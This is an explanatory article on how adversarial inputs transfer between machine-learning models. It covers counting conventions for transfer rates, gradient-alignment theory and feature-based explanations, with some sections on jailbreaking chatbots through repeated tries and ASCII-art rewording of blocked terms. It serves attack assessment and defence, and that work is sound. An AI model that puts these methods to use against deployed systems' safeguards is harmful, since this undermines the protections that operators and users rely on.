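# Predicting how far an adversarial input transfers between related AI systems

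## Adversarial inputs, and how transfer is counted

An adversarial input is an image, text or sound that somebody has deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong or forbidden output. For example, an unnoticeable change to a photograph can make an image classifier name the wrong animal, and an odd run of words added to a request can make a chatbot answer something it would normally refuse. Attackers usually find the alteration by optimising the input against a source model, whose inner workings they can inspect. The same input, unchanged, often makes another model fail too. This second model is called the target model, and transfer means that an input tuned only to the source model also succeeds on the target.

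Because adversarial inputs can transfer between models, secrecy protects a model less than one might expect. Even if a company keeps its model's weights (the numbers that are adjusted in training and determine the model's behaviour) private, an attacker can prepare inputs on a related public model and send them in. When a new attack is published, the people who assess and defend systems therefore have to ask whether it will also work on the models they are responsible for. The answer depends on what the two models have in common and, to a surprising degree, on how transfer is counted.

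### How an attacker finds an adversarial input

Training changes a model's weights so as to lower its loss, a number that is large when the model gives the correct answer little probability. An attack runs the same machinery in the other direction: the weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the input so as to push the loss up. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, write the task as

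maximise L(f(x′), y) over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original input, y its correct label, f the model, L the loss and x′ the altered input. The limit ε matters as much as the loss, since without it an attacker could simply swap a photograph of a cat for one of a dog. For images the limit usually applies to the largest change in any single pixel value. Wang and colleagues set it at 16/255: an ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and none of them may move by more than 16.

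To climb the loss, the attacker computes its gradient with respect to the input, which is a list of slopes, one per pixel value. Each slope gives the direction in which a small change to that value raises the loss, and how steeply. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that one step is often enough. They moved every pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction its slope pointed:

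x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 raised one small neural network's error rate from about 1% to 89.4%. A far smaller step, with ε at 0.007, made the image-recognition network GoogLeNet change its answer for a photograph of a panda to "gibbon". That step is about the finest gradation an 8-bit image file can hold. Most later attacks take many small steps and pull the result back inside the limit after each one.

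The problem can also be posed in reverse, as a search for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took this approach in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and found that small optimised changes reduced accuracy more than much larger random noise. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on pixels scaled from 0 to 1, left the digits hardly readable to a person, but a classifier still got 51% of them right. Optimised changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero on the network they were tuned to.

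Limits on changes are harder to set for text than for images, because words are discrete and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts as a pixel's shade can. The altered text also usually has to keep its meaning. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US standards institute NIST, describes a case in which a chatbot blocked a forbidden term in plain English but responded to the same term drawn as a picture made of keyboard characters. A pixel limit doesn't apply to such an attack, so anyone testing a language model has to state some other restriction, such as how much text the attacker may add, or say that there is none.

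What the attacker knows is separate from what the attacker may change. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of it, except perhaps its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues place a range of grey-box cases in between, such as an attacker who knows the architecture but not the weights. A direct attack is a white-box attack on the target itself, and it is the natural baseline for measuring transfer. Some black-box attacks also tune their input to the target by sending it hundreds of queries and observing how its answers change. Their success does not count as transfer, even though the attacker never had the weights, because the target's own answers shaped the input.

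### The parts two systems may share

A deployed system is a chain of parts, and a pair of systems can share any of them:

- Preprocessing or tokenizer: the fixed steps that resize an image, or that cut a text into the units a model reads.
- Encoder: the part that turns an image or sound into internal numbers, which in many chatbots a small adapter then passes to the language model.
- Backbone: the design of the main network, such as one particular ResNet or Transformer.
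- Weights: the trained numbers themselves, which developers can copy from one model to another in whole or in part.
- Training data: the examples used in pretraining (the first, general training) or in fine-tuning (the later, shorter training for a particular task).
- Later safety training: the stage in which developers train a finished language model to refuse certain requests.
- Filters: separate programs that check what goes into a model or what comes out of it.

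Two models with the same backbone may share no weights, because the backbone is only the network's architecture. A filter in front of a target model can make the whole system fail less often than the model does alone. If 20% of a set of altered inputs make the model fail, and the filter stops three quarters of those, the model's failure rate is 20% and the system's is 5%. Both figures are correct, so anyone making a prediction has to specify whether it is about the model or the system.

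### The discovery of transfer

People were evading machine-learned filters well before deep learning. Vassilev and colleagues trace the study of such attacks to theoretical work in 1988 and to 2004 papers on linear spam filters. They credit two groups with independently discovering in 2013 that following the gradient is an effective general method of attack.

Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial examples" and tested each altered digit on models other than the one it was tuned to. Many of the digits fooled those models too, although the group had expected the exact alteration to be an accident of one training run. They then split the MNIST training images into two separate halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Inputs tuned to the first network made the second fail 5.9% of the time. This effect was small, since random noise of the same size gave 2.4% and the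 unaltered digits about 2%. When they increased the standard deviation of the alterations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the failure rate rose to 43%, while noise of the larger size still gave under 3%. A transfer rate is therefore hard to interpret without the limit on the size of the alteration.

Transfer in the experiment was also asymmetric. Inputs tuned to a network with two layers of 200 units made one with two layers of 100 units fail in 20.3% of cases, while the rate in the opposite direction was 6.6%. A transfer rate therefore has to be given as "from A to B", with the source first, rather than "between A and B".

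The other group approached transfer from computer security. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), the online version of a 2013 paper by Battista Biggio and colleagues, compares an adversary who has perfect knowledge of a classifier with one who lacks it. The second adversary trains a stand-in on separate data, labeled by the real classifier if possible, and attacks the stand-in. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 chapter, reports that this method reliably evades the real classifier. However, a stand-in trained on the target's own answers is built to resemble the target, so high transfer from it is little evidence of how well attacks transfer between models developed independently.

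By the end of 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced a one-step attack that needed little compute, which let anyone with two models measure transfer. Researchers have since reported many measurements, but in several incompatible units.

### Four rates from one test

In a hypothetical test of 1,000 inputs, the source model handles all of them correctly before alteration, and the target handles 900 correctly. An attacker alters every input to make the source fail, and succeeds on 800. The target fails on 250 of the 1,000 altered inputs. These include the 100 it got wrong before, so 150 failures are new. Of the 800 altered inputs that make the source fail, the target originally handled 720 correctly, and it now fails on 140 of those 720.

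| What the tester counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All failures of the target on altered inputs | 250 of 1,000 | 25% |
| New failures, among inputs the target handled correctly before | 150 of 900 | 16.7% |
| New failures of the target on inputs that also defeat the source, among all inputs | 140 of 1,000 | 14% |
| The same new failures, among inputs that defeat the source and that the target handled correctly before | 140 of 720 | 19.4% |

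The two models are the same in every row, yet the highest figure is nearly twice the lowest. Whether "about 15%" is a good forecast depends on how transfer is counted, which the forecaster did not specify.

Each row suits a different purpose. The 25% is the target's failure rate on the altered inputs, including mistakes it would have made without the attack. The 16.7% isolates the harm done by the alteration. It is the share of inputs the target handled correctly before alteration that it fails on afterward, and the unqualified term *transfer rate* should refer to this figure. A figure with any other denominator needs that denominator written beside it. The 14% is the attacker's yield across all inputs, including those on which the attack failed against the source. The 19.4% is useful to a security team that reads about an attack known to work on another model and wants the chance that it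 works on theirs.

The source withstood the alteration on 180 inputs that the target had originally gotten right. The target failed on 10 of these after alteration, or 5.6%, compared with 19.4% when the source also failed. This suggests that an alteration's success on the source helps predict its success on the target. If the two rates were equal, the alterations would be hurting the target in a way unrelated to the source, as plain noise might.

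An apparent transfer result can disappear when it is counted by the second row instead of the first. Szegedy and colleagues tested a linear classifier trained under a penalty so heavy that it performed badly on everything. It failed on 21.1% of the digits altered to fool a two-layer neural network, which looks like transfer in about one case out of five, but it also failed on 21.2% of the same digits when they were unaltered.

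Subtracting the target's errors before the alteration from its errors afterward gives only the net effect, because an alteration aimed at the source can by chance correct one of the target's old errors. If it had corrected 20 of the 100 in the worked example, the total of 250 would contain 170 new failures instead of 150, and the transfer rate would be 18.9%. Counting the new failures exactly requires a record of the target's result on each input before and after the alteration.

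Published papers use different denominators for the transfer rate. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026), in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, count only images that the target classified correctly before alteration, as in the second row. Wang and colleagues divide the target's failures by all altered inputs, as in the first. The two rates are nearly equal for an accurate target but may differ for a weak or heavily defended one, and they seem to differ in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, who tuned inputs to a ResNet-50 and tried them on a range of other networks. Three closely related attacks scored 32.8%, 17.7% and 37.4% on Inception-v3, an ordinary network. The same three scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% on a network hardened by adversarial training, which means training on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Because the hardened network's rate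 hardly changes with the attack, it probably consists largely of errors the network already made on unaltered images. The hardened network may well be the safer of the two, even though its rates are higher. Vassilev and colleagues, writing about defences, complain that results in the field are "routinely incomparable" because papers differ in assumptions and methods. This is also true of transfer rates, even when two papers describe their rate in the same words.

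### Transfer measured against a direct attack

The retained share is the transfer rate divided by the success rate of a direct attack of the same type on the same target. It shows how a transferred attack compares with a direct one. A transfer rate of 16.7% is close to the direct rate if a direct attack would succeed one time in five, but far below it if a direct attack would succeed nearly every time. If the direct attack succeeds on 90% of the 900 inputs in the worked example, the retained share is 16.7 / 90, or about 18.5%.

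The measure is only as reliable as the direct attack in its denominator. In an early example, Goodfellow and colleagues tested two versions of a digit classifier, one trained normally and one hardened by training on adversarial inputs. A one-step attack aimed directly at each version produced error rates of 89.4% on the normal one and 17.9% on the hardened one. Inputs tuned to the hardened version gave an error rate of 40.9% on the normal one, a retained share of 46%. (Both versions made errors on only about 1% of unaltered digits, so the choice of denominator hardly matters.) Inputs tuned to the normal version gave an error rate of 19.6% on the hardened one, slightly above the direct attack's 17.9%, so the retained share was 109%.

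The inputs tuned to the normal version probably did better against the hardened classifier than the direct attack did because the direct attack was weak. An attacker with full access to the hardened classifier could always have borrowed those inputs, so a competent direct attack should have done at least as well. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) recounts how researchers first believed that adversarial training of this kind withstood white-box attacks, then found that it owed part of its success to gradient masking, in which a model's gradients stop giving the attacker useful directions while its weaknesses remain. A retained share near or above 100% is a reason to strengthen the direct attack before drawing any conclusion about how alike two models are.

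A strong direct attack on the source does not necessarily transfer well to the target. In the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, the one-step attack succeeded on 49.2% of inputs against its ResNet-50 source and 11.9% against a Vision Transformer, which has a quite different design. A plain attack of many steps succeeded on 99.6% against the source and 7.5% against the Vision Transformer. A reported rate should therefore include the type of attack, along with the limit and the denominator.

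### Any error or a chosen one

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong answer the attacker chose in advance. The distinction disappears for a two-way classifier, such as a detector that labels an image real or fake, because only one wrong answer is possible. With a thousand possible labels the distinction is large, because two models can both misclassify an input but give different wrong answers.

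Goodfellow and colleagues measured in two ways how often models make the same errors. They took digits that an untargeted attack had made a deep network misclassify and gave them to a simple linear classifier. The linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network in 54.6% of all cases, and in 84.6% of the cases where it was wrong. It therefore failed on about 65% of the inputs (54.6 divided by 84.6). A third classifier, built on a different principle, scored 16.0% and 54.3% on the two measures, so it failed on about 29%. The linear and third classifiers differ on the first measure mostly because the linear one fails more often, and less because its errors match the deep network's more often.

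A forecaster can use the untargeted success rate as an upper limit on the targeted rate for the same inputs, but not as an estimate of it. An attacker has a harder time making a system mistake a stop sign for one particular other sign than making it fail to recognise the stop sign.

### Several sources and several tries

The cases so far have involved one source model and one target. An attacker with five source models can produce five altered versions of each input and submit them all to the target. The *best-of-many rate* is the share of inputs for which at least one version works.

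Suppose each of five sources alone gives a transfer rate of 17%. If all five defeat the target on exactly the same inputs, the best-of-many rate is also 17%. If their successes are independent, the chance that all five fail on a given input is 0.83 to the fifth power, or 39%, so the best-of-many rate is 61%. If their successes never overlap, it is 85%. The average over sources is 17% in all three cases, so it doesn't show which one holds. The difference can be large in practice. Mamede and colleagues report mean rates of about 7% and 20% for two attacks from a single source, against 64% when a success by any attack from any source in a restricted pool counts.

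The attacker behind the higher figure is called an oracle because they must know which version works. An attacker who can submit every version and watch the results has that knowledge, so the best-of-many rate applies. An attacker with only one attempt has to choose a version beforehand. If that choice is no better than a guess, the chance of success is the average over sources, which is 17% however large the collection is.

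The same arithmetic applies to repeated tries, though the cause is different. An ordinary image classifier returns the same answer each time it receives the same file, so trying again gains nothing. Chatbots usually pick their words partly at random, so a prompt that is refused once may get an answer on a later try. If a prompt has a 5% chance of success on each try and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, in ten tries and exceeds 50% in fourteen.

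Assuming independence can mislead, though, because prompts with very different success rates can still average 5% per try. If one prompt in twenty works every time and the rest never do, ten tries per prompt still succeed on only 5% of prompts. If half the prompts have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, ten tries succeed on about 33%. A tester who has recorded only the overall average cannot tell these cases apart, so the calculation that yields 40% becomes a guess. Running each prompt several times and recording its results separately lets the tester distinguish them, apart from sampling error.

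### Who decides that an attack on a language model worked

An image classifier's output can be checked against the correct label, but a chatbot returns prose, so a person or a program has to judge whether the attack succeeded. The simplest rule counts every answer that is not a refusal as a success. This rule overcounts successes, because an answer that is not a refusal can still be useless to the attacker. It may wander off the subject, repeat the question in other words, or confidently give a procedure that would not work.

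Suppose testers send 1,000 altered requests to a target, which refuses 700 and answers 300. A knowledgeable reader finds that 120 of the answers contain the requested content. The rate is 30% under the first rule, which counts every answer, and 12% under the second, which counts only those 120. The first rule may also inflate the rate more for some models than for others. A small model that rarely refuses and knows little can look far more vulnerable than a large one under the first rule and less vulnerable under the second. If the large model is the source and the small one is the target, the ranking of transfer rates may be reversed.

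Expert readers are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model as the judge, which also makes errors. Suppose an automatic judge recognises 90% of the truly useful answers and wrongly passes 10% of everything else. If 120 of the 1,000 responses are real successes, it passes 108 of them plus 88 failures, so the reported success rate is 19.6%. If the target is instead a more distantly related model, on which the attack works 10 times in 1,000, the judge passes 9 real successes and 99 failures, and the reported rate is 10.8%. The true rate has fallen from 12% to 1%, but the reported rate has fallen only by about half. These errors distort low transfer rates the most, because nearly all the responses are then failures that the judge could wrongly pass.

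The remedy is to send the target the same requests unaltered and have the same judge mark the responses under the same rule, much as the worked example treats the 100 old errors. Some requests will count as successes even without an attack, because the target answers them anyway or because the judge passes responses that it should not. Vassilev and colleagues list public collections of test requests for language models, including JailbreakBench and HarmBench. A shared collection makes two studies easier to compare, but it does not replace an unaltered run on the target in question.

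## Why an attack tuned to one model can work on another

An attacker who tunes an input to the source model learns nothing about the target, so if the input also works on the target, the two models must have something in common. Close to a given input, each model's loss is roughly linear, so a change that raises one model's loss also raises the other's if the two losses slope in similar directions. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) expressed this idea as a formula in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and tested it on small classifiers. Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses the quantities in that formula but has also found cases where they are misleading.

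### The first-order estimate

Let g_s be the gradient of the source's loss at the original input, and g_t the gradient of the target's loss at the same input. Each can be pictured as an arrow pointing in the direction in which that model's loss rises fastest. Suppose the attacker may move the input by a total distance of at most ε, where distance means the square root of the sum of the squared changes (an L2 limit, unlike the earlier limit on the largest change to any single pixel). As long as the source's loss is close to a plane, the best move against it has length ε and points along g_s:

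δ = ε · g_s / ‖g_s‖

Here ‖g_s‖ is the length of the arrow. To find the effect on the target, multiply each pixel's change by the target's slope for that pixel and add up the results. This gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ δ · g_t = ε · ‖g_t‖ · cos(g_s, g_t)

The cosine, which researchers call gradient alignment, is 1 when the two arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. In a direct attack the source is the target, so the cosine is 1 and the loss rises by ε · ‖g_t‖. Gradient alignment is therefore the fraction of the direct attack's rise in loss that a transferred attack achieves. The formula does not include the length of the source's gradient, so a source's own fragility does not by itself make its transferred attacks stronger.

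If ε = 0.5, the target gradient has length 8 and the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack raises the target's loss by 0.5 × 8 × 0.3 = 1.2, while a direct attack raises it by 4.0. The target's answer changes when the increase exceeds the input's margin, which is the rise in loss needed for a wrong answer to overtake the correct one. The transferred attack therefore changes the answer for an input with a margin of 1.0 but not for one with a margin of 2.0, although a direct attack would change both.

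Dividing the margin by the length of the target's gradient gives the approximate distance from the input to the target's decision boundary, the surface on which its answer changes. The two inputs in the example lie 0.125 and 0.25 from the boundary, and the transferred attack moves both of them 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 towards it. The attack transfers, on this estimate, if

ε · cos(g_s, g_t) ≥ distance from the input to the target's boundary

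When comparing models, distances are safer to use than gradient lengths. For a two-way classifier, Demontis and colleagues use a loss proportional to the model's score. Multiplying every score by ten makes the gradient ten times longer, but it also makes every margin ten times larger and changes none of the classifier's answers. They warn that gradient lengths are comparable only between models trained with the same learning algorithm. In their tests, a logistic classifier had the longest gradients but was not the most vulnerable model.

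The formula also shows why random noise has so little effect. In d dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed arrow is typically about 1/√d in size and is equally likely to be positive or negative. For a digit image of 784 pixels, that typical size is 0.036, so noise of length 0.5 would move the loss in the example up or down by about 0.14, compared with 1.2 for the transferred attack. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it is below 0.003, so even a cosine of 0.1 between two image classifiers is nearly forty times what chance would give.

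When the limit applies to each pixel separately, as in the one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, changing a pixel raises the target's loss if the two models' slopes have the same sign there and lowers it if the signs differ. If the pixels with matching signs account for 65% of the target's total absolute slope, the transferred attack achieves 65 − 35 = 30% of the direct attack's effect. This percentage measures transfer as the cosine does, but the two generally differ for the same pair of models.

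### Low alignment, high transfer

The cosine is the ratio of two rises in loss, while the retained share is a ratio of failure counts. The margins determine how many failures each rise causes, so a cosine of 0.3 does not imply a retained share of 30%. Suppose every input to the target has the same gradients as the example, and only the margins vary. The loss then always rises by 1.2 under the transferred attack and by 4.0 under the direct one.

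| Margins of the inputs | Flipped by the transferred attack | Flipped by the direct attack | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All below 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 4 | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| Spread evenly from 1 to 3 | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| All between 2 and 4 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

So a target with thin margins can fail on every transferred input even when its gradients have little in common with the source's. The table also shows why transfer rates depend so strongly on the size of the alteration. If ε doubles to 1.0, the transferred rise becomes 2.4, and the third row goes from 10% to 70%. The same effect may explain the sharp increase in transfer that Szegedy and colleagues saw when they enlarged their alterations.

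Thin margins also leave the attacker with many directions that work. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that up to 1/α² directions at right angles to one another can each achieve a fraction α of the direct attack's rise. If the direct attack achieves a rise of 4.0 and an input needs only 1.0, there are up to 16 such directions. If it needs 2.0, there are up to four. On a pair of simple digit networks, with changes of length up to 5, they found an average of 44 such directions that fooled the source, about 25 of which also fooled the target. Random mixtures of the successful directions fooled the source 99% of the time and the target 89% of the time. For two convolutional networks, the usual design for images, an average of 15 directions fooled the source and 2 of those also fooled the target.

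Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far apart the decision boundaries of two digit-recognition networks lie. Along the attack direction from a test image, the source's boundary was 1.64 away on average, and the target's boundary was 0.32 from the source's. An alteration of length 5 goes well past both. Replacing the target with an adversarially trained version widened the gap to 0.63, still far too small to stop the attack. An alteration that only just crosses the source's boundary may not cross the target's, so a low transfer rate for the smallest successful alterations is weak evidence of how well larger ones transfer.

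### The source's own peculiarities

Demontis and colleagues name three influences on transfer. The first two, the target's sensitivity (measured by the length of its gradient) and gradient alignment, appear in the formula. The third is the stability of the source, which they measure by the variance of its loss at a given input across retrainings on fresh samples of the same kind of data.

A made-up example shows how instability lowers alignment. Suppose each model's gradient is the sum of a shared part of length 3, which the data produce in any model, and a private part of length 4, which comes from chance details of one training run. If all the parts are at right angles to each other, each gradient has length 5 and the cosine between the two gradients is 9/25, or 0.36. If the source's private part shrinks to length 1 and the target stays the same, the cosine rises to 9 / (3.16 × 5), or 0.57.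 The attack then transfers better to the target because less of the attacker's perturbation budget goes into exploiting quirks that only the source has.

Experiments by Demontis and colleagues fit this. They trained several kinds of classifier to tell handwritten eights from nines, each in a simple version, trained with a strong penalty on complexity, and a more complex one. They trained the sources and targets on separate sets of 5,900 digits. Complex targets were more vulnerable to direct attack than simple ones of the same kind. Attacks made on simple sources transferred better on average, even when those sources were trained on only a fifth of the data. Gradient alignment on the unaltered digits correlated with the ratio of the target's error under transferred attack to its error under direct attack. The main findings also held for Android malware detection. However, both tasks have only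 two classes, and the models were tiny by present standards.

Instability reduces transfer further when an attack takes many steps. The attack climbs towards a peak of the source's loss, and if that peak is narrow and peculiar to the source, the target's loss may have barely risen there. Ma, Farahmand and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment*, show loss surfaces of this shape for a ResNet-50 and a Vision Transformer. They chose an input on which transfer had failed, so their pictures illustrate the mechanism but can't be used to judge how common it is. The mechanism would explain why, in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, a many-step attack did better than the one-step attack on the source but worse on a Vision Transformer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) makes the related point that attacks built on adversarially trained sources exploit more general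 features and therefore transfer to a wider range of targets.

### Where the estimate breaks down

The gradient of a linear classifier's score is the same everywhere and equals the model's weights, so the formula gives the exact change in the score for an alteration of any size. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that, for linear models with margin-based losses, transfer depends directly on how similar the two models are.

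Neural networks have curved losses, so the estimate's error grows with the square of the distance. If the target's gradient can change by up to 16 per unit of distance, curvature can add or subtract up to ½ × 16 × 0.5² = 2.0 in the worked example. The estimate is 1.2, but the true value could be anywhere between −0.8 and 3.2. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025), which extends earlier work by Yang and colleagues, derives an upper bound on transfer from gradient similarity, gradient length, curvature and the two models' error rates. The bound holds only for small ε.

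Gradients in real models do change this much. Ma and colleagues report that the average length of a ResNet-50's gradient was 0.056 on unaltered photographs and 0.453 on attacked ones, an eightfold increase. For a Vision Transformer, it rose from 0.060 to 0.184. This is probably partly because the usual training loss is almost flat wherever a model is confident and correct, so the gradient at the original image is a poor guide to the gradient where the loss is higher. Using gradients from unaltered photographs in the formula will therefore tend to underestimate how much a successful attack raises the loss.

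An attack can transfer even to a model whose gradient is zero almost everywhere, such as a decision tree. A tree's output changes only in steps, so the first-order estimate predicts no effect. Demontis and colleagues examined a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and found a tree that called a digit an eight if one particular pixel was above 0.002 and a nine otherwise. An attack tuned to a different model had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028, which changed the tree's answer from nine to eight. On the malware data, where the attack altered only a few features, the forests were much more robust.

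*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) reports the recent result that is hardest to reconcile with the formula. It compares 50 trained models of the fruit fly's motion vision with convolutional networks trained on the same task. The attacks alter a film of moving stripes so that the model reports the wrong direction of motion. Between convolutional networks of the same size, the average cosine was −0.08, so under the formula a typical transferred attack should slightly help the target. Yet half of the attacks transferred at a fixed size limit. The fly models had an average cosine of 0.14 and a transfer rate of 61% at that limit, but when Dhawan reduced each attack to the smallest size that worked on its source, the convolutional networks had the higher rate, 29% compared with 15% for the fly models. Uniform noise at the attack's minimum size never reversed the reported direction in 660 tries, so general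 damage to the film is unlikely to explain the transfer.

The study tested only six convolutional networks, and individual pairs can have a positive cosine even when the average is not positive. Still, a plausible reason for the mismatch is that the successful attacks add motion in the opposite direction, which Dhawan considers consistent with their sizes. Any model that detects motion should respond to enough opposing motion, whatever its gradient at the starting point.

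The cosine has a second weakness when models have been hardened against attack. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) points out that these models' gradients are close to zero on most pixels, but a cosine over the whole image is computed as if every pixel contributed. A more faithful comparison would measure how the models differ near the altered input. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) proves a bound on how much effect the attack loses between source and target, based on how much the two groups of models differ on such inputs. However, a forecaster needs the target's losses on those inputs to evaluate the bound, and with that access they could run the attack itself.

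### Why gradients align at all

Two separately trained models often have similar gradients, although the formula doesn't require it. The simplest reason is that they learned from similar data. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with an alteration that used no source model. They averaged all the threes and all the sevens in a digit collection, then shifted each test image along the difference between the two averages, away from its own class. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model, from 99.3% to 43% for a simple neural network, and from 99.9% to 76% for a convolutional network. People could still read the digits, although some images showed a faint trace of the other digit. All three models were sensitive to a direction computed from the data alone, though the convolutional network was less so.

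Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a more general explanation in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. Training rewards a model for using any pattern that predicts the label, including what they call non-robust features, which are meaningless to people and can be erased or reversed by a tiny change. Training a second model on the same kind of data rewards it for using the same features, so a change that reverses one of them can mislead both models.

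In one experiment, researchers altered photographs until a model misclassified them, for example by calling a dog a cat, and then labelled them with the model's wrong answers. To a person, a training set full of such pictures looks mislabelled, but a new network trained on it still learns to classify ordinary, unaltered pictures correctly. The alterations that made the model see a cat must have contained something predictive of real cats, and the new network must have been able to use it.

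Later researchers have disputed how separate these fragile features are from the ones people see. Ma and colleagues summarise evidence that models share the features that are meaningful to people, while the imperceptible ones vary with network design and chance differences in training. On that evidence alone, fragile features would explain transfer poorly. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as the more robust ones, which suggests a way to reconcile the two views. Two models could then share a pattern but differ in how they detect it, roughly matching the split between the shared and private parts of the gradient in the example above.

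The newest theory attributes transfer to how networks store what they learn, rather than to the data. A network often represents more features than it has internal dimensions, which is called superposition. It can't give each feature a direction at right angles to all the others, so activating one also slightly activates others. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) argue that attacks exploit this interference and transfer between networks that arrange their features similarly.

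A test of the idea used small artificial networks that had to represent several classes in a layer with fewer dimensions than classes. The networks differed only in their random starting point, and all of them classified more than 95% of inputs correctly. When the input features were statistically independent, each network arranged them differently and attacks transferred 5% of the time. When features tended to occur in pairs, the pairs constrained the arrangement and the rate was 33%. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks ended up with nearly the same arrangement and the rate was 98%. The angles between features have to match, but rotating the whole arrangement doesn't change the best attack. In a control experiment with enough dimensions for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial input.

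The older explanation, that the models were trained on similar data, is too coarse, because networks with identical data distributions and designs had transfer rates anywhere from 5% to 98%. The rate depended on how tightly the correlations in the data constrained the solution. Natural images are full of correlations, and Stevinson and colleagues found that image classifiers trained from different random starts developed similar patterns of interference between classes. Their theory implies that attacks are likely to transfer between such classifiers, but the similarity doesn't measure how often they do. They claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) goes further and explores the possibility that superposition is the primary cause.

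### Two accurate classifiers must share some weaknesses

A different line of argument ignores how models work and asks only how accurate they are. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, proved that under certain assumptions two classifiers that mostly agree must have perturbations in common. They assume that a generator produces the images, by drawing a random vector with d normally distributed entries and turning it into a picture. The generator is smooth, which in the simplest case means that moving the vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most L · t. The two classifiers disagree on at most a fraction δ of the pictures, and no class is so large that its share plus δ exceeds one half. Then the fraction of pictures for which a single change of length η or less alters both classifiers' answers is at least

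1 − √(π/2) · e^(−η²/(2L²)) − 2δ

For η = 2L the middle term is 0.17. If each classifier is wrong on at most 2.5% of pictures, they disagree on at most 5%, and the guaranteed fraction is 1 − 0.17 − 0.10 = 73%. The bound for a single classifier is the same without the last term, so requiring one change to work on both lowers the guaranteed fraction by 2δ. This reduction is smaller when the two models are more accurate.

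The relative size of a change of length 2L depends on the generator. If the scale is set so that L is 1 and a typical picture has a length of about √d, the change is about 20% of the picture's length for d = 100 and 2% for d = 10,000. The theorem therefore implies that a small change is enough only if natural images come from something like a smooth generator with very many dimensions.

There is reason to doubt that natural images come from the smooth, high-dimensional generators the theorem assumes. The theorem applies to any classifier, including a person sorting photographs, so small changes that fool people should also exist. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence, and write that if human vision is robust to small changes, such generators can't be the right model of natural images. The theorem is best taken as an explanation of why shared perturbations are unsurprising, not as a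 basis for estimating how far an attack will transfer.

It also guarantees only that a shared perturbation exists. An attacker who can see the source alone has no particular reason to find it.

### Fragile models with no transfer between them

Tramèr and colleagues built a case in which attacks do not transfer between two models, even though both are accurate and vulnerable to direct attack. They were testing the hypothesis that attacks transfer between any two such models. On ordinary images of threes and sevens, the hypothesis held for a linear model and a quadratic model, which can also use products of pixel values. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of attacks transferred.

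They then added a marker to two pixels in the centre of each image. In a three, one pixel was positive and the other negative, and in a seven, both had the same sign, so the product of the two pixels identified the digit perfectly. A linear model can't compute a product, so it ignored the marker and kept using the strokes. The quadratic model relied on the marker. Each model was still easy to fool, the linear one by the usual small changes to the image and the quadratic one by changing signs in the centre, but neither attack worked on the other model.

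If one model uses only the strokes and the other only the two central pixels, their gradients have no pixel in common. The cosine in the formula is then zero, and changing only one model's pixels cannot affect the other. Applying both changes at once fools both models, so a shared perturbation does exist, which is consistent with the theorem of Fawzi and colleagues. But an attacker who sees only one of the models would have no reason to change the other model's pixels.

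The marker is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues leave open whether any real dataset behaves like this. Stevinson and colleagues come close to the same result with artificial networks of the same design. All of their networks were accurate and vulnerable to attack, yet the transfer rate between them was 5%. A forecaster therefore can't predict a high transfer rate just from knowing that the target is vulnerable and does the same job as the source.

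A partial failure of transfer, in which both models misclassify the input but in different ways, is much more common. Suppose the target model gives the correct label a score of 5.0, label A a score of 3.0 and label B a score of 4.0. An attack that made the source model answer A lowers the correct label's score on the target to 3.6, raises A's to 3.8 and leaves B's unchanged. The target now answers B, so the attack has transferred as an untargeted attack but failed as one aimed at A.

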